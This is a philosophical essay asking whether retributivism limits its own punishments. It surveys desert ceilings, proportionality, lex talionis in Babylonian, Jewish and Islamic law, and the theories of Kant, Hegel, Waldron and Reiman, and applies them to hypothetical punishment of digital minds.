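# Whether Retributivism Limits Its Own Punishments: Lex Talionis, Desert as a Ceiling, and Digital Suffering

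## What retributivism claims and how it could limit punishment

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoing by itself justifies punishment, because the wrongdoer deserves it, whether or not the punishment does anyone any good. Consequentialist theories, its main rivals, justify punishment by its effects, which include deterring other people, keeping dangerous people locked up and sometimes reforming them. Desert is what a person is due, good or bad, because of what he or she has done. Conduct deserves criminal punishment only if it is culpable as well as wrong. Someone who takes a stranger's computer, honestly and reasonably believing it is his own, has done something wrong but is not at fault, so he deserves no punishment.

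In the current text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), Leora Dahan-Katz and Alec Walen define retributivism by three claims. The first is that people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer punishment in proportion to those wrongs. The second is that it is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment, even if nothing else comes of it. The third is that nobody may punish a person who does not deserve it, or punish anyone more than is proportionate to the wrong.

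The claim that deserved punishment is good in itself relies on an intuition, which Dahan-Katz and Walen illustrate with an invented case. A judge must sentence a rapist. Illness has since left him incapable of violence, and he has enough money to live on without stealing. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, on condition that he report regularly to a prison there and let the state film him in prison clothes. The public would see the films, believe he was suffering and be deterred. Actually imprisoning him would serve no further practical purpose, but many people still find the island sentence unjust. Critics suspect that this reaction is only resentment, which would make it a poor guide to what justice requires.

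The ban on punishing people more than they deserve has a wider following. McLeod (2023), in *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, reports that sentencing scholars treat it as a consensus norm in American law and culture. She quotes a Supreme Court justice's example of a mandatory life sentence for overtime parking, which might deter very well but would still be unjust. The philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote in *Retributivism* that many thoughtful people are sure it is wrong to punish the innocent, or to punish the guilty beyond their guilt, but are far less sure that a past crime gives any reason to punish apart from deterrence. He used the term positive retributivism for the view that desert gives a reason or a duty to punish, so that punishing too little is also a failure of justice. He used negative retributivism for the view that desert only prohibits punishing the innocent and punishing the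 guilty more than they deserve.

### One robbery and three kinds of retributivist

Suppose that a man robs a shop at knifepoint, and that everyone who argues about his sentence agrees on one thing: five years in prison is the most that desert allows. That figure is his punishment ceiling, the most severe punishment that desert permits for the offence. (All the numbers here are invented.)

If a robber deserves five years in prison, a positive retributivist holds that justice requires five years and permits no more. On this view, a two-year sentence leaves three deserved years unserved, which is a loss even if he never robs again. Michael Moore, whose version many critics treat as the whole theory, holds that an offender's desert is a sufficient reason to punish and that society has a duty to act on it. He allows exceptions to this duty, accepting that other goods can outweigh the small good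 of punishing a minor wrong and that the drawbacks of punishment count against it.

Limiting retributivism is the view that desert sets upper and lower bounds on a sentence, and that other aims determine where it falls between them. Norval Morris, its best-known proponent, thought our judgements of desert were too imprecise to fix a single penalty but could fix a range of penalties that are "not undeserved" (Frase, 2008, *Limiting Excessive Prison Sentences Under Federal and State Constitutions*). For the robber, the range might be two to five years, and a court would choose a term within it by asking how likely he is to rob again, or what would help him stop. The 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the ranges for different crimes can overlap, with the awkward consequence that a dangerous robber might serve longer than a murderer who no longer threatens anyone.

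For a negative retributivist, the range starts at zero. The robbery removes an objection to punishing the man, but the reason to punish him has to come from deterrence or some other benefit. He gets a month if that would protect the public as well as five years would, and he goes free if punishing him would achieve nothing.

None of the three would give him six years. If a twenty-year term would deter a dozen other robbers, a consequentialist has to take that seriously, but the three retributivists can all refuse it for the same reason. McLeod describes a real case of this kind, that of Gary Ewing, whom a California judge sentenced to twenty-five years to life for stealing three golf clubs. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, and its plurality opinion relied on the state's interest in incapacitating and deterring repeat offenders. A dissenting justice remarked that nobody had defended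 Ewing's treatment on retributive grounds.

Even people who believe in both a lower and an upper limit on punishment treat the lower one as less strict. According to the 2014 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, excessive punishment wrongs the offender in the same way as punishing an innocent person, though not quite as much. Lenient punishment does not seem to wrong anyone in particular, and any system with plea bargaining has to tolerate a good deal of it. Frase (1997), in *Sentencing Principles in Theory and Practice*, summarises Morris's theory as saying that desert sets upper limits and only occasionally lower ones. Lippke (2013), in *Just Sentencing*, a review of Frase's book, describes the upper limits in Frase's own later model as strict and the lower limits as less so.

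Positive and negative retributivists may agree that the robber should get five years, but the positive retributivist treats the deserved sentence as a target as well as a ceiling. If she came to believe that he deserved fifty years, she would have a reason to impose fifty, whereas the negative retributivist would only lose an objection to it. Any argument that enormous punishments are deserved is therefore a bigger problem for the positive view.

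Dahan-Katz and Walen argue that the negative view contradicts itself. If desert sets the limit, then the offender must deserve punishment up to that limit, and if he deserves it, there is a reason to give it to him. Yet negative retributivists deny that there is any such reason. One way out is to say that the man forfeits part of his right against punishment by robbing the shop. Mackie described a similar view, permissive retributivism, on which a guilty person loses immunity in proportion to guilt. But this proportionality needs defending, since it is unclear why the amount forfeited should depend on the gravity of the wrong rather than, say, the public's need for protection. Dahan-Katz and Walen conclude that such theorists should stop calling themselves retributivists. This is partly a dispute over a label, but it also suggests that a limit not based on desert might be set at a different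 level.

### Ranking crimes and fixing amounts

The five-year figure used so far was an assumption. Retributivists derive their figures from proportionality, which can mean two different requirements. Ordinal proportionality requires graver offences to receive graver punishments, and equally grave offences to receive equal ones. It ranks penalties without fixing their amounts. Cardinal proportionality requires each offence to receive a punishment that fits it in absolute amount. The lex talionis, the principle that the punishment should equal the wrong, as in "an eye for an eye", is a cardinal theory because it bases the size of the penalty on the size of the injury.

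Ranking has a good rationale. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist von Hirsch argues that punishment expresses blame, so a court that gives one robber a longer term than another for the same conduct treats him as more to blame when he is not. Von Hirsch objects to limiting retributivism for the same reason, since its ranges let equally blameworthy people receive quite different sentences. But ranking alone doesn't determine how severe the punishments should be overall. The table lists invented prison terms for four crimes, followed by the same terms multiplied by a hundred.

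| Crime, from least to most grave | Original term | The same term times a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1 month | 8 years and 4 months |
| Burglary | 1 year | 100 years |
| Robbery | 5 years | 500 years |
| Murder | 20 years | 2,000 years |

Both columns rank the crimes in the same order and keep the same ratios between sentences. A murderer serves four times as long as a robber, and a robber five times as long as a burglar. A judge using only ordinal proportionality would have no basis for preferring one column to the other, or for objecting to a third in which every sentence was a million times longer.

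Walen makes the point with smaller numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*. A code could rank every crime correctly on a scale of fines from $1 to $100, or on a scale of prison terms from 40 to 60 years. The first would fine a murderer $100 and the second would imprison a litterer for 40 years, yet both rank the crimes correctly. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years for pickpocketing, which is disproportionate however carefully the code grades other crimes.

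Von Hirsch largely accepts that ranking crimes does not settle how severe the overall scale of penalties should be. He writes that how much hardship expresses how much blame is partly a convention, and that raising or lowering every penalty by the same proportion may only change the convention. He still wants moderate scales because harsher penalties make the law more like a bare threat and less of an appeal to conscience. That may be right, but the argument depends on his account of blame, and a retributivist who does not share that account can ignore it. A punishment ceiling needs at least a rough cardinal judgement of how much punishment a crime deserves. Whether desert can supply one is the anchoring problem, which critics of retributivism emphasize.

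The multiplied column has a further defect when applied to human prisoners. The burglar, the robber and the murderer would all die in prison long before their terms diverged, so three crimes of very different gravity would in practice receive the same penalty. A retributivist who cared only about ranking would have grounds to object. Where prison is the main punishment, mortality gives even a purely ordinal code something like a cap, because the worst crime can take up a lifetime at most and every less serious crime must receive a shorter sentence. This limit is crude, and a state willing to torture could get round it. It also comes from a contingent fact of human biology rather than from desert.

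### What digital punishment would change

Digital punishment is the punishment of a mind that runs on a computer, whether the mind was uploaded from a brain or created on the computer. It is hypothetical, and whether a computer could host a mind that suffers is disputed. Suppose that one could, and that the mind is responsible for what it did and can understand the punishment as condemnation, which are the ordinary conditions for deserving punishment. Several limits on punishment that no penal code ever had to state would then disappear.

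One is lifespan. A digital mind need not age, so a state could carry out every sentence in the right-hand column of the table, in full and in the correct order. This is prolonged punishment, which extends far beyond a human lifespan as the punished mind experiences it. A computer might also run a mind faster than a brain does. At a thousand times human speed, the murderer's 2,000-year sentence would take two calendar years. The philosopher Rebecca Roache has discussed both lengthened and accelerated sentences.

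Intensity is a third limit. A human body under extreme pain faints, goes into shock or dies, but whoever controlled the software might be able to prevent this. A digital person could also be copied. A hundred copies of one murderer, each serving the original twenty-year sentence, would undergo 2,000 years of punishment between them. It is unclear whether each copy would deserve the whole penalty, a share of it or none, a question that doesn't arise with human criminals. Amplified punishment is punishment made more severe by technical means, through faster running, greater intensity or more copies. The effects multiply, so one calendar year at a thousandfold speed in a hundred copies comes to 100,000 experienced years, even without any increase in intensity.

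Some familiar retributive reasoning would need to change for digital minds. Walen points out that severity has at least two dimensions, harshness and duration, and that retributivists have a reason to prefer short, harsh punishments to long, mild ones. The longer a sentence lasts, the more likely the offender is to die before completing it, or to change so much that punishing him for the old crime no longer makes sense. The worry about death largely goes away for a mind that does not age. But the worry about change remains, because a mind that has experienced a thousand years since the crime may have little in common with the one that committed it, even if only one calendar year has passed.

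A ceiling written in calendar years would also fail to limit punishment, since a state could keep to a five-year maximum while its prisoner lived through five thousand years. How bad that is depends on how severity is measured. Adam Kolber, a critic of retributivism, argues that retributivists must count how punishment feels to the person punished, and on his view the accelerated sentence is clearly far more severe. Von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth measure severity by how far a punishment interferes with interests that people generally share, such as freedom of movement, privacy and the choice of companions. They had in mind people who all experience time at the same rate. Their measure extends naturally to treat five thousand experienced years without privacy as a greater loss than five, but a code would have to state this explicitly.

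How much amplified punishment appeals to retributivists depends on what they think wrongdoers deserve. Many think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a machine could deliver more suffering. Others think they deserve to lose their liberty, to have their will humbled, or to feel proper guilt, and it is far from obvious that inhumanly intense pain would bring a mind any closer to feeling guilty.

In the dispute over Ewing's golf clubs, public safety was the argument for an excessive sentence, and desert was an argument for restraint. Public safety would be a poor explanation for a two-thousand-year sentence for murder, because a state that can hold a digital mind securely gains little protection from making it suffer. Desert would have to be most of the reason for the punishment and the only limit on it. Suppose a retributivist community, meaning a self-governing group whose penal code rests on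 desert, has the machines to impose such a sentence and a murderer to punish. If it reasons consistently, would it refuse such punishments itself?

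## Limits on retaliation in legal and religious texts

Lawmakers in the ancient Near East matched penalties to injuries long before philosophers wrote about proportionality. Jews, Christians and Muslims later held similar rules as scripture. A retributivist community in one of these traditions could therefore consult texts it already accepted as authoritative before it sentenced anyone to two thousand years.

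### Hammurabi's graded penalties

The Babylonian king Hammurabi issued the best-known early collection of laws in about 1752 BCE. As translated in Milestone Documents' *Code of Hammurabi (Long Version)*, the laws took an eye from an *awilu*, a free man of the upper class, if he blinded another awilu. If his victim had a lower rank, he paid silver instead. The table lists the penalty an awilu faced for causing each injury.

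| Injury | Victim of the awilu class | Victim a commoner | Victim an awilu's slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding an eye | Loss of an eye | 60 shekels of silver | Half the slave's value |
| Knocking out a tooth | Loss of a tooth | 20 shekels | No rule |
| Beating a pregnant woman so that she dies | Death of the offender's daughter | 30 shekels | 20 shekels |

The code required equal injury only between social equals. An awilu who slapped another of the same standing paid 60 shekels, and a commoner who slapped another commoner paid 10, but an awilu's slave who slapped an awilu lost an ear. The penalties for theft were not based on equality. Burglars and robbers were put to death, and so was a thief who took a commoner's ox and could not repay it tenfold.

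The daughter in the table had done nothing wrong. Similarly, if a badly built house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son had to die. These rules matched the penalty to the injury by balancing the two families' losses, but they punished innocent people, which even negative retributivists forbid.

The code also does not look like a softening of harsher laws. The Laws of Eshnunna, from another city in what is now Iraq, are probably slightly older. According to *Lex Talionis* (2017), an essay from the Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation, an Iranian human rights group, they set fines of one mina of silver, or 60 shekels, for an eye and 10 shekels for a slap. Hammurabi's code kept those amounts for commoners but required an eye for an eye among the upper class.

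It is unclear how often Babylonian courts blinded anyone. The foundation quotes the scholar Tikva Frymer-Kensky, who regarded the Mesopotamian collections as closer to legal philosophy than to law that judges applied. Letters, contracts and records of lawsuits are better evidence of practice than the collections.

### The talion and the forty lashes in the Hebrew Bible

The lex talionis appears three times in the Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible. In Exodus 21, it appears in a law about men who strike a pregnant woman while fighting each other. If she miscarries or gives birth early but suffers no serious injury, the offender pays a fine. If there is serious injury, the penalty is "life for life, eye for eye", and likewise for teeth, hands, feet, burns, wounds and bruises. Hammurabi's code required the death of the offender's daughter in almost the same situation. The Torah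 has no such penalty, and Deuteronomy 24:16 forbids putting children to death for what their parents did.

Leviticus 24 applies the talion to anyone who injures a neighbour, and requires the same law for foreigners and natives. Deuteronomy 19 applies it to a malicious witness, who must suffer whatever he tried to bring on the person he accused. The judges are to show him no pity, and the stated purpose is that others will hear of the punishment and be afraid.

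Deuteronomy 25:1–3 sets a different kind of limit. When a judge sentences a guilty man to a flogging, the number of strokes depends on his offence but may never exceed forty. The stated reason is that more would degrade "your brother" in your eyes.

This passage combines proportionality with a fixed maximum. If a man's offence deserved fifty strokes, the judge could still order only forty. The maximum is independent of desert and comes from concern for the man's standing as a member of the community, which he keeps despite his crime. Later rabbis lowered the maximum to thirty-nine and required the court to estimate how many strokes the man could bear. One of them, Rabbi Hananiah ben Gamliel, took the word "brother" to mean that a man was a brother again once he had been flogged.

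For digital minds, a limit on the number of strokes would be as easy to evade as a limit in calendar years, since a single stroke could last a year. The reason for the limit, to avoid degrading the person punished, is harder to evade, because making a mind suffer for a thousand years would presumably degrade it more than a forty-first lash degrades a human being.

### Why the rabbis required money for an eye

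The Mishnah, a compilation of Jewish oral law from about 200 CE, makes anyone who wounds another person liable for five kinds of damages: the injury itself, pain, medical costs, lost time and humiliation. The court values the injury by estimating how much less the victim would sell for as a slave. The Mishnah does not list blinding the offender as a possible penalty.

Later rabbis tried to show that the Torah had meant monetary compensation, and pages 83b–84a of Bava Kamma, a tractate of the Talmud, preserve their arguments. Rabbi Dostai ben Yehuda argued that one man's eye may be large and another's small, so taking one for the other would not be equal. This is a well-known argument for the monetary reading, but the rabbis in the discussion rejected it. In the translation in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 84*, they reply that a court executes a small man who has killed a large one, taking a life for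 a life whatever the size of the bodies, so it could equally take sight for sight.

Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai asked how a court could take an eye from a blind man who had blinded someone. The answer was that the court would have to let him go, but that this was no reason to spare offenders who could see.

Abaye, a fourth-century rabbi, came closest to stating a punishment ceiling. He cited a teaching that the Torah prescribes an eye for an eye, and not an eye and a life for an eye. But a weak man might die while the court was blinding him, and then he would have lost both. The others in the discussion did not deny that this would be more than the Torah prescribed, but replied that the court could examine the man first and leave him unpunished if he was too weak. If he passed and died anyway, his death was an accident for which nobody was liable, as when a man died during a flogging that the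 court had judged he could survive. On this view, the ceiling limits the punishment a court intends to inflict, but does not forbid every risk of exceeding it.

Rav Zevid's argument bears on whether severity depends on how a punishment feels. The Torah makes an offender pay for his victim's pain as well as for the injury. Rav Zevid thought this would make no sense if the offender also lost an eye, because he would have suffered the same pain. The others answered that the victim might be more delicate and have suffered more, in which case the offender would owe money for the difference. They were willing, at least for the sake of argument, to treat two identical injuries as unequal because one hurt more. An accelerated sentence raises the same issue on a far larger scale.

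The arguments that survived were about wording. Two rely on phrases that would be redundant if the Torah meant a literal eye. The last, from Rav Ashi, compares the word "for" in "an eye for an eye" with the same Hebrew word in Deuteronomy 22, where a rapist pays the young woman's father fifty shekels. These arguments give the monetary reading authority among observant Jews. But they don't explain why blinding someone would be wrong, so a community that doesn't consider the Torah binding would learn little from them.

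Some ancient sources also differed from this reading. Josephus, a Jewish historian of the first century, wrote that a man who maimed another should lose the same limb unless the victim agreed to accept money. The Talmud reports Rabbi Eliezer's opinion that the verse means an actual eye. The rabbis found this hard to believe, and Rav Ashi reinterpreted it as a view about how to calculate the payment.

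The rabbis could require payment in money and still hold that the offender deserved worse. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier of Jewish law, wrote that a man who maims another deserves to lose the same limb, and that this is why he must pay. A commentator quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 84* adds that heaven may still exact what an earthly court cannot. On both views, human courts must stop short of what the offender deserves. Anyone who wants to limit punishment in a retributivist community can use this reasoning to ask for restraint without arguing that a terrible crime deserves less.

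### Qisas and the requirement of equality

*Qisas*, the Islamic law of equal retaliation, covers deliberate killing and deliberate injury. The victim, or the victim's heirs after a killing, may demand retaliation, accept blood money (*diya*) instead, or pardon the offender. The *hudud*, fixed punishments for offences against God such as theft, do not allow this choice.

Qur'an 5:45 gives a list like the one in Exodus, including a life for a life and an eye for an eye, and then praises giving up retaliation as an act of charity. Verse 16:126 limits believers' retaliation to the harm they suffered, but says patience is better. Verse 17:33 gives a murdered person's heirs authority to seek redress, but forbids them to go too far in killing. Verse 2:178 threatens anyone who goes too far after a settlement, which a commentary in *Mushaf View* interprets as referring to someone who accepts blood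 money and then kills the offender anyway. The Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation reports that powerful Arabian tribes had been taking two lives for one, or a free man for a slave. Limiting retaliation to one life was a real restriction on that custom.

Like Mackie's permissive retributivism, these verses set a maximum on what the injured side may take but no minimum. A state may still have its own reasons to punish a man whose victim has pardoned him, but that punishment would not be qisas.

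Islamic jurists derived a stricter rule from the requirement of equality. According to *Loss of limb*, an explanation of the conditions for retaliation, a court may order an amputation only if the amputation can match the original injury without being worse. The cut therefore has to be at a joint, such as the wrist or elbow, or at another clear boundary. Deep wounds to the trunk and broken bones, except teeth, do not qualify. A lecturer in Muslim Central's *FQP05 Fiqh of Penalties* explains that if a man shatters someone's arm, nobody can be sure of breaking his into the same pieces, whereas a cut through the joint can be equal. Where the court cannot ensure equality, the victim receives compensation instead.

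This rule is more cautious than a simple ban on excessive punishment. A court that cannot tell whether a retaliatory fracture would be worse than the original must not inflict it, even though it might be milder.

The schools of Islamic law disagree about what has to be equal in retaliation (qisas). Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists generally exclude retaliation for injuries to bones other than teeth. Malik ibn Anas, the founder of the Maliki school, allowed it for a deliberately broken arm or leg, although his school excludes fractures that endanger life. Amanullah shows in *Is Qisas (Just Retribution) for Intentionally Bodily Harm Entirely Based on Ijma'?* that Hanafi jurists also required the two people to be equal in freedom and sex for retaliation for an injury. Most jurists of the other Sunni schools did not require equality of sex. When a Muslim killed a non-Muslim, however, the Hanafis could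 allow retaliation, while Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali jurists ruled it out, according to an encyclopedia entry on iiab.live.

The demand for equality therefore protected some offenders because of who their victims were. Under the Hanafi rule, a free man who cut off a slave's hand did not lose his own as punishment. Iran, whose law follows the Shi'a tradition, still has a similar inequality. Article 550 of its penal code sets the blood money for killing a woman at half that for a man, according to IHRDC (2014), a group that documents human rights abuses in Iran.

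An Iranian case shows how retaliation for an injury can work today. In 2004 Majid Movahedi blinded Ameneh Bahrami by throwing acid in her face after she refused to marry him. She demanded qisas, or retaliation in kind, and in 2008 a court ordered that he be blinded with drops of acid in his eyes. The authorities postponed the punishment in May 2011. That July, when Movahedi was already in hospital for the procedure, Bahrami pardoned him but still asked for blood money.

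The sentence matched the loss of her sight and did not reproduce the burns to her face, so it stayed within the ceiling. The court was still ready to blind him, and the equality rule would not have prevented it. He kept his sight only because Bahrami, his victim, changed her mind. Article 347 of the current code, in the translation in the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center's *Islamic Penal Code of the Islamic Republic* (2013), lets the holder of the right to retaliation forgive at any stage, including while officials are carrying out the sentence.

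The equality rule would still forbid punishing a broken arm with a thousand years of digital pain, because it bans retaliation that exceeds the original injury. But its exemption for injuries that nobody can reproduce depends on the limits of surgery. If a machine could inflict the exact experience of a shattered arm on a digital offender, jurists who barred retaliation only because they couldn't ensure equality would no longer have a reason to bar it.

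### Was the talion a rule of restraint?

Many modern writers see these texts as attempts to limit violence. Fish (2008), then a judge on the Supreme Court of Canada, argues in *An eye for an eye* that the talion was an early expression of restraint and proportionality, not the barbaric law of retribution in kind that people mistake it for. He finds the same principle in modern Canadian sentencing law. Titus (1986), in *Restitutionary Purpose of the Criminal Law*, goes further and argues that the talion was about restitution and protected people against revenge. The Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation, which opposes the death penalty in Iran, calls the talion a ceiling on punishment rather than a floor.

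In *Deterrence of Wrongdoing in Ancient Law*, Parisi, Pi and colleagues explain why feuding tribes might have wanted such a ceiling. Early custom often allowed revenge greater than the original harm. In Genesis 4, for example, God promises sevenfold vengeance on anyone who kills Cain. If each side treats the other's revenge as a new offence and retaliates in the same proportion, the violence grows. If each act does twice the harm of the one before, the tenth is 512 times as harmful as the first. The talion limits revenge to the harm of the original offence, which gives the offender's tribe less reason to strike back.

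The account is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. At least one Mesopotamian city, Eshnunna, punished injuries with fines in silver before Hammurabi's code prescribed blinding, so the talion did not always replace a harsher penalty. The account also treats the limit as a way to keep the peace. Waldron points out in *Lex Talionis* that the talion only determines which punishment is appropriate and fits several theories of why anyone should punish. If its upper limit existed to prevent feuds, it would give little protection to a digital prisoner with no tribe to avenge him.

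The biblical wording supports Fish on one point, because "an eye for an eye" rules out taking a life for an eye. Abaye relied on this limit, which holds even if the phrase is read literally. Miller, in *Eye for an Eye*, argues that people often meant the talion literally, and The Scholar's Stage's *Vengeance As Justice*, a commentary on his book, describes it as a careful attempt to match the punishment to the wrong. The talion also discouraged avengers from taking too much, since they would be liable for the excess.

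But the talion also required punishment, as well as limiting it. Deuteronomy 19 forbids judges to pity the false witness, which warns them against punishing too little. Numbers 35:31 similarly forbids accepting a ransom for the life of a murderer. In these cases the deserved penalty is a target, as it is for a positive retributivist.

Many other biblical penalties also exceed the wrong by ordinary standards. Exodus 21 prescribes death for cursing one's parents. In Leviticus 24, the talion appears in the middle of a story in which the Israelites stone a man to death for blasphemy. Eight verses after the limit of forty lashes, Deuteronomy 25 orders that a woman's hand be cut off if she seizes a man's genitals to help her husband in a fight, and again forbids pity. Roman law also combined restraint and severity. Parisi and colleagues note that the Twelve Tables, from the fifth century BCE, allowed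 retaliation in kind for a maimed limb if the parties could not agree on compensation, but also let a householder kill a thief he caught at night.

Slaves had much less protection. Under Exodus 21, a master who destroys a slave's eye or tooth must free the slave, but does not lose his own eye or tooth. If he beats a slave who survives for a day or two and then dies, he goes unpunished because the slave was his property. The rule about eyes and teeth still gave slaves real protection, since freedom was worth a great deal and Hammurabi's code offered an injured slave nothing. But the demand for equal return did not extend to everyone. A community that regarded digital minds as property could repeat this pattern and exclude them from its limits on punishment altogether.

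Fish's claim therefore holds for the size of the penalty when one free person injures another, but it is much weaker as a description of these legal systems as a whole. Someone in a community that follows one of these systems who objected to a thousand-year sentence for murder could still cite the forty lashes, Abaye's argument or the Islamic rule about broken bones, and other members could not dismiss these as outsiders' ideas.

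These texts do not show how the communities behaved. According to the Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation, there is no record of an ancient Israelite court mutilating anyone under the talion, so practice may have been milder than the wording. The rabbis' ruling about money was not enforced in Babylonia. The discussion in Hadran explains that Jewish courts there did not collect damages for injuries that one person inflicted on another, because they had no properly ordained judges. The rabbis who worked out the mild interpretation there therefore did not have to apply it to violent offenders. The Bible also includes stories of unlimited revenge. In the book of Judges, the Israelites respond to the rape and killing of one woman by making war on the tribe of Benjamin, slaughtering people and animals and burning every town they reach.

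## Philosophical theories of equal return

Scripture can give believers a reason to obey the talion without explaining why equal return would be just. Philosophers who defend the principle have had to explain this, and their explanations affect how much punishment it allows. Waldron states the traditional idea as a rule about actions, under which the punishment should be the same act as the offence, except that the offender is now on the receiving end.

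Torture is the hardest case for this rule. Suppose a man has tortured a captive for a month. A court that must do the same to him has to employ a torturer, which many people find repellent even if they think he deserves it. Kant, Hegel, Waldron and Jeffrey Reiman all avoid the conclusion that the court must torture him, but some of their solutions allow enormous punishments of other kinds.

### Kant on equality and degrading punishment

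In 1797, Immanuel Kant held that public justice must set punishments by a principle of equality, which he compared to the pointer on a pair of scales. In the passages Waldron quotes, Kant claims that anyone who does an undeserved evil to another does it to himself. A thief, for example, makes everyone's property insecure, so he should lose the security of owning anything. He still has to eat, and the state will not feed him for free, so he must work for the state as a convict. Kant accepts that this makes the thief a slave, either for a fixed period or indefinitely.

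Waldron interprets this as an exercise in universalisation, in which the punishment shows the offender what it would be like for him if everyone acted as he did. It is less clear why anyone would be obliged to show him this. Kant says that a murderer condemned to death cannot complain of injustice, and that everyone would laugh if he did. But even if he has no complaint, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to execute him. Kant thought there was such a duty, even for a society about to dissolve itself.

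Kant accepted no substitute for the death penalty in cases of murder. He argued that life, however miserable, is not the same kind of thing as death, so the murderer must die. But he added that the execution must involve no maltreatment that would make "an abomination of the humanity residing in the person suffering it". A murderer who tortured his victim must therefore be executed without torture, so he suffers less than he inflicted.

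Like the biblical limit of forty lashes, this proviso can hold a punishment below what the offender deserves. Waldron thinks its purpose is to protect the moral character of the punishers, which would suffer if they tortured anyone. Kant's theory of punishment itself presupposes respect for humanity, so the proviso is not an arbitrary exception. The philosopher Hugo Bedau objected that anyone who accepts limits on how the state may kill can no longer claim that "a life for a life" is enough by itself to justify execution. Even if he is right, his objection damages only Kant's case for the death penalty, not the ban on torture.

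Humanity in Kant's sense is roughly the capacity for rational choice. A digital mind responsible enough to deserve punishment would presumably have this capacity, so the proviso should protect it from extreme pain. It is less clear that the proviso would rule out a very long sentence. Kant accepted convict slavery of indefinite length, and he proposed castration as the punishment for rape because he thought that raping the rapist would itself be a crime against humanity. A Kantian could argue that ten thousand years of confinement would degrade anyone, but Kant's own examples would give that argument little support.

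### Hegel on equal value

In 1821, G. W. F. Hegel ridiculed literal matching by imagining a criminal with only one eye, or no teeth. He thought that a crime and its punishment should instead be equal in "value". Robbery and imprisonment look nothing alike, but a court can compare them because both are injuries. Hegel made an exception for murder, since he thought that only death could equal the value of a life, which is the whole of a person's existence.

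Hegel's theory deals easily with the torturer, because the court only needs a penalty as bad as a month of torture, and a long prison term may be enough. But someone has to decide how long the term should be. A milder substitute for torture has to last longer, and the idea of equal value sets no limit on its length. Suppose the court judges that a month of torture is as bad as fifty years in prison (an invented figure). If it adds crimes together, a man who tortured twenty people for a month each would deserve a thousand years, and a digital prisoner could serve the whole term.

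### Waldron on the features that make an act wrong

Waldron thinks Hegel's approach loses the point of the talion. A torturer might learn from a long prison term how wrong his act was, but not what made it wrong. On Waldron's version, the punishment should share some or all of the features that made the offence wrong. In a murder, the relevant feature is the intentional killing of a human being, not that it happened on a Tuesday or involved an antique weapon.

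The right description of a crime may be quite abstract. A murderer who uses a semi-automatic weapon both shoots and kills his victim, but the killing is what makes the act murder, so the talion gives no reason to shoot him in particular. Waldron then asks why killing is wrong. Deliberately putting someone into an irreversible coma seems about as bad, so perhaps both acts are wrong because they end a person's conscious direction of his or her own life. Highly restrictive confinement might do the same, in which case a defender of the talion need not support execution. For fraud, which makes economic life less predictable, Waldron suggests community service on days that a probation officer chooses arbitrarily at the last minute.

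Torture is a problem for this method because pain is plainly part of what makes torture wrong. One of Waldron's solutions is to reproduce only some of the features that make it wrong. For example, torture also puts one person completely in another's power, and imprisonment reproduces some of that. His other solution is to treat the talion as one consideration among several, which the others can outweigh. He worries that officials who carry out floggings or sexual punishments would become sadistic, and he thinks this can be a good enough reason to give up equal return.

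The worry about officials would be weaker if software carried out the punishment, since nobody would have to stand over the prisoner, but someone would still have to design and start the program. Waldron also dislikes the pleasure that some of the public take in executions, which automation would not prevent.

Describing a crime abstractly can also lead to a worse punishment. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer used Waldron's method to argue that the talion does not require the death penalty. He held that murder is wrong because it permanently removes every opportunity for positive experiences, and that lifelong solitary confinement in drab conditions would do the same to the murderer. Lenta (2015), in *The Lex Talionis, the Purgative Rationale, and the Death Penalty*, replies that no real prison could do this, because an inmate might still enjoy a bland meal or a memory. If a prison did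 remove every good experience and leave the bad ones, it would be worse than execution. A digital prison might do this by controlling what the prisoner could feel, and under Kramer's description of the wrong, the punishment would have no end date.

Waldron's theory also gives little guidance about amounts. He calls it qualitative, meaning that the punishment should be similar to the crime but need not be equal or proportionate to it. Kramer agreed in a 2010 review for Jotwell, describing Waldron's talion as an alternative to both cardinal and ordinal proportionality. If a man has held someone captive for two years, the theory suggests confining him, but it does not obviously determine for how long. A court could count the length of the captivity among the features that made it wrong, since two years are worse than a day, but it would then be measuring amounts again. If the court ignored the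 length, the talion would set no ceiling on the sentence.

### Reiman on the top of a range

Reiman (1985), in *Justice, Civilization, and the Death Penalty*, opposes executing murderers but accepts that they deserve it. He takes from Kant the idea that a rational person who treats others in a certain way implicitly authorises them to treat him the same way, and from Hegel the idea that a crime places the criminal above his victim and punishment restores their equality. Reiman concludes that the offender deserves suffering equal to what he imposed, and that the victim has a right to impose it. The victim has no duty to do so, because victims may forgive. Once there is a state, it exercises the right on the victim's behalf and decides how far to use it.

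This gives a range of just punishments with the talion at the top. A punishment is too light to fall within the range if nobody could impose it while sincerely believing that the offender deserved equal return. A small fine for rape would therefore be an injustice to the victim. Reiman's range exists because other moral considerations can justify giving an offender less than he deserves, whereas Morris's reflects imprecise judgements of desert.

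Reiman can therefore hold that the torturer deserves torture and that torturing him would not be unjust, but that we still ought not to do it. He holds this even if no prison term could equal the harm. He also considers a man who has murdered several people. Under strict equality, the state could bring him to the brink of death and revive him once for every victim but one, and then execute him. Reiman calls this monstrous. It would be easy to do something similar to a digital offender, since an operator could delete him and restore him from a copy once for each victim.

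Reiman argues that a society becomes more civilised by refusing to torture even people who deserve it. Torture involves intense pain and one person's complete subjection to another, and the torturer has to harden himself against someone begging him to stop. By refusing to do this, a society shows how horrible it considers torture and encourages its members to tolerate less cruelty. Reiman cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim's historical evidence that punishments became milder as societies developed. He accepts that a trend can be bad, but argues that this one is a gain for creatures who are vulnerable to pain, as long as the milder punishments do not endanger anyone or do an injustice to victims.

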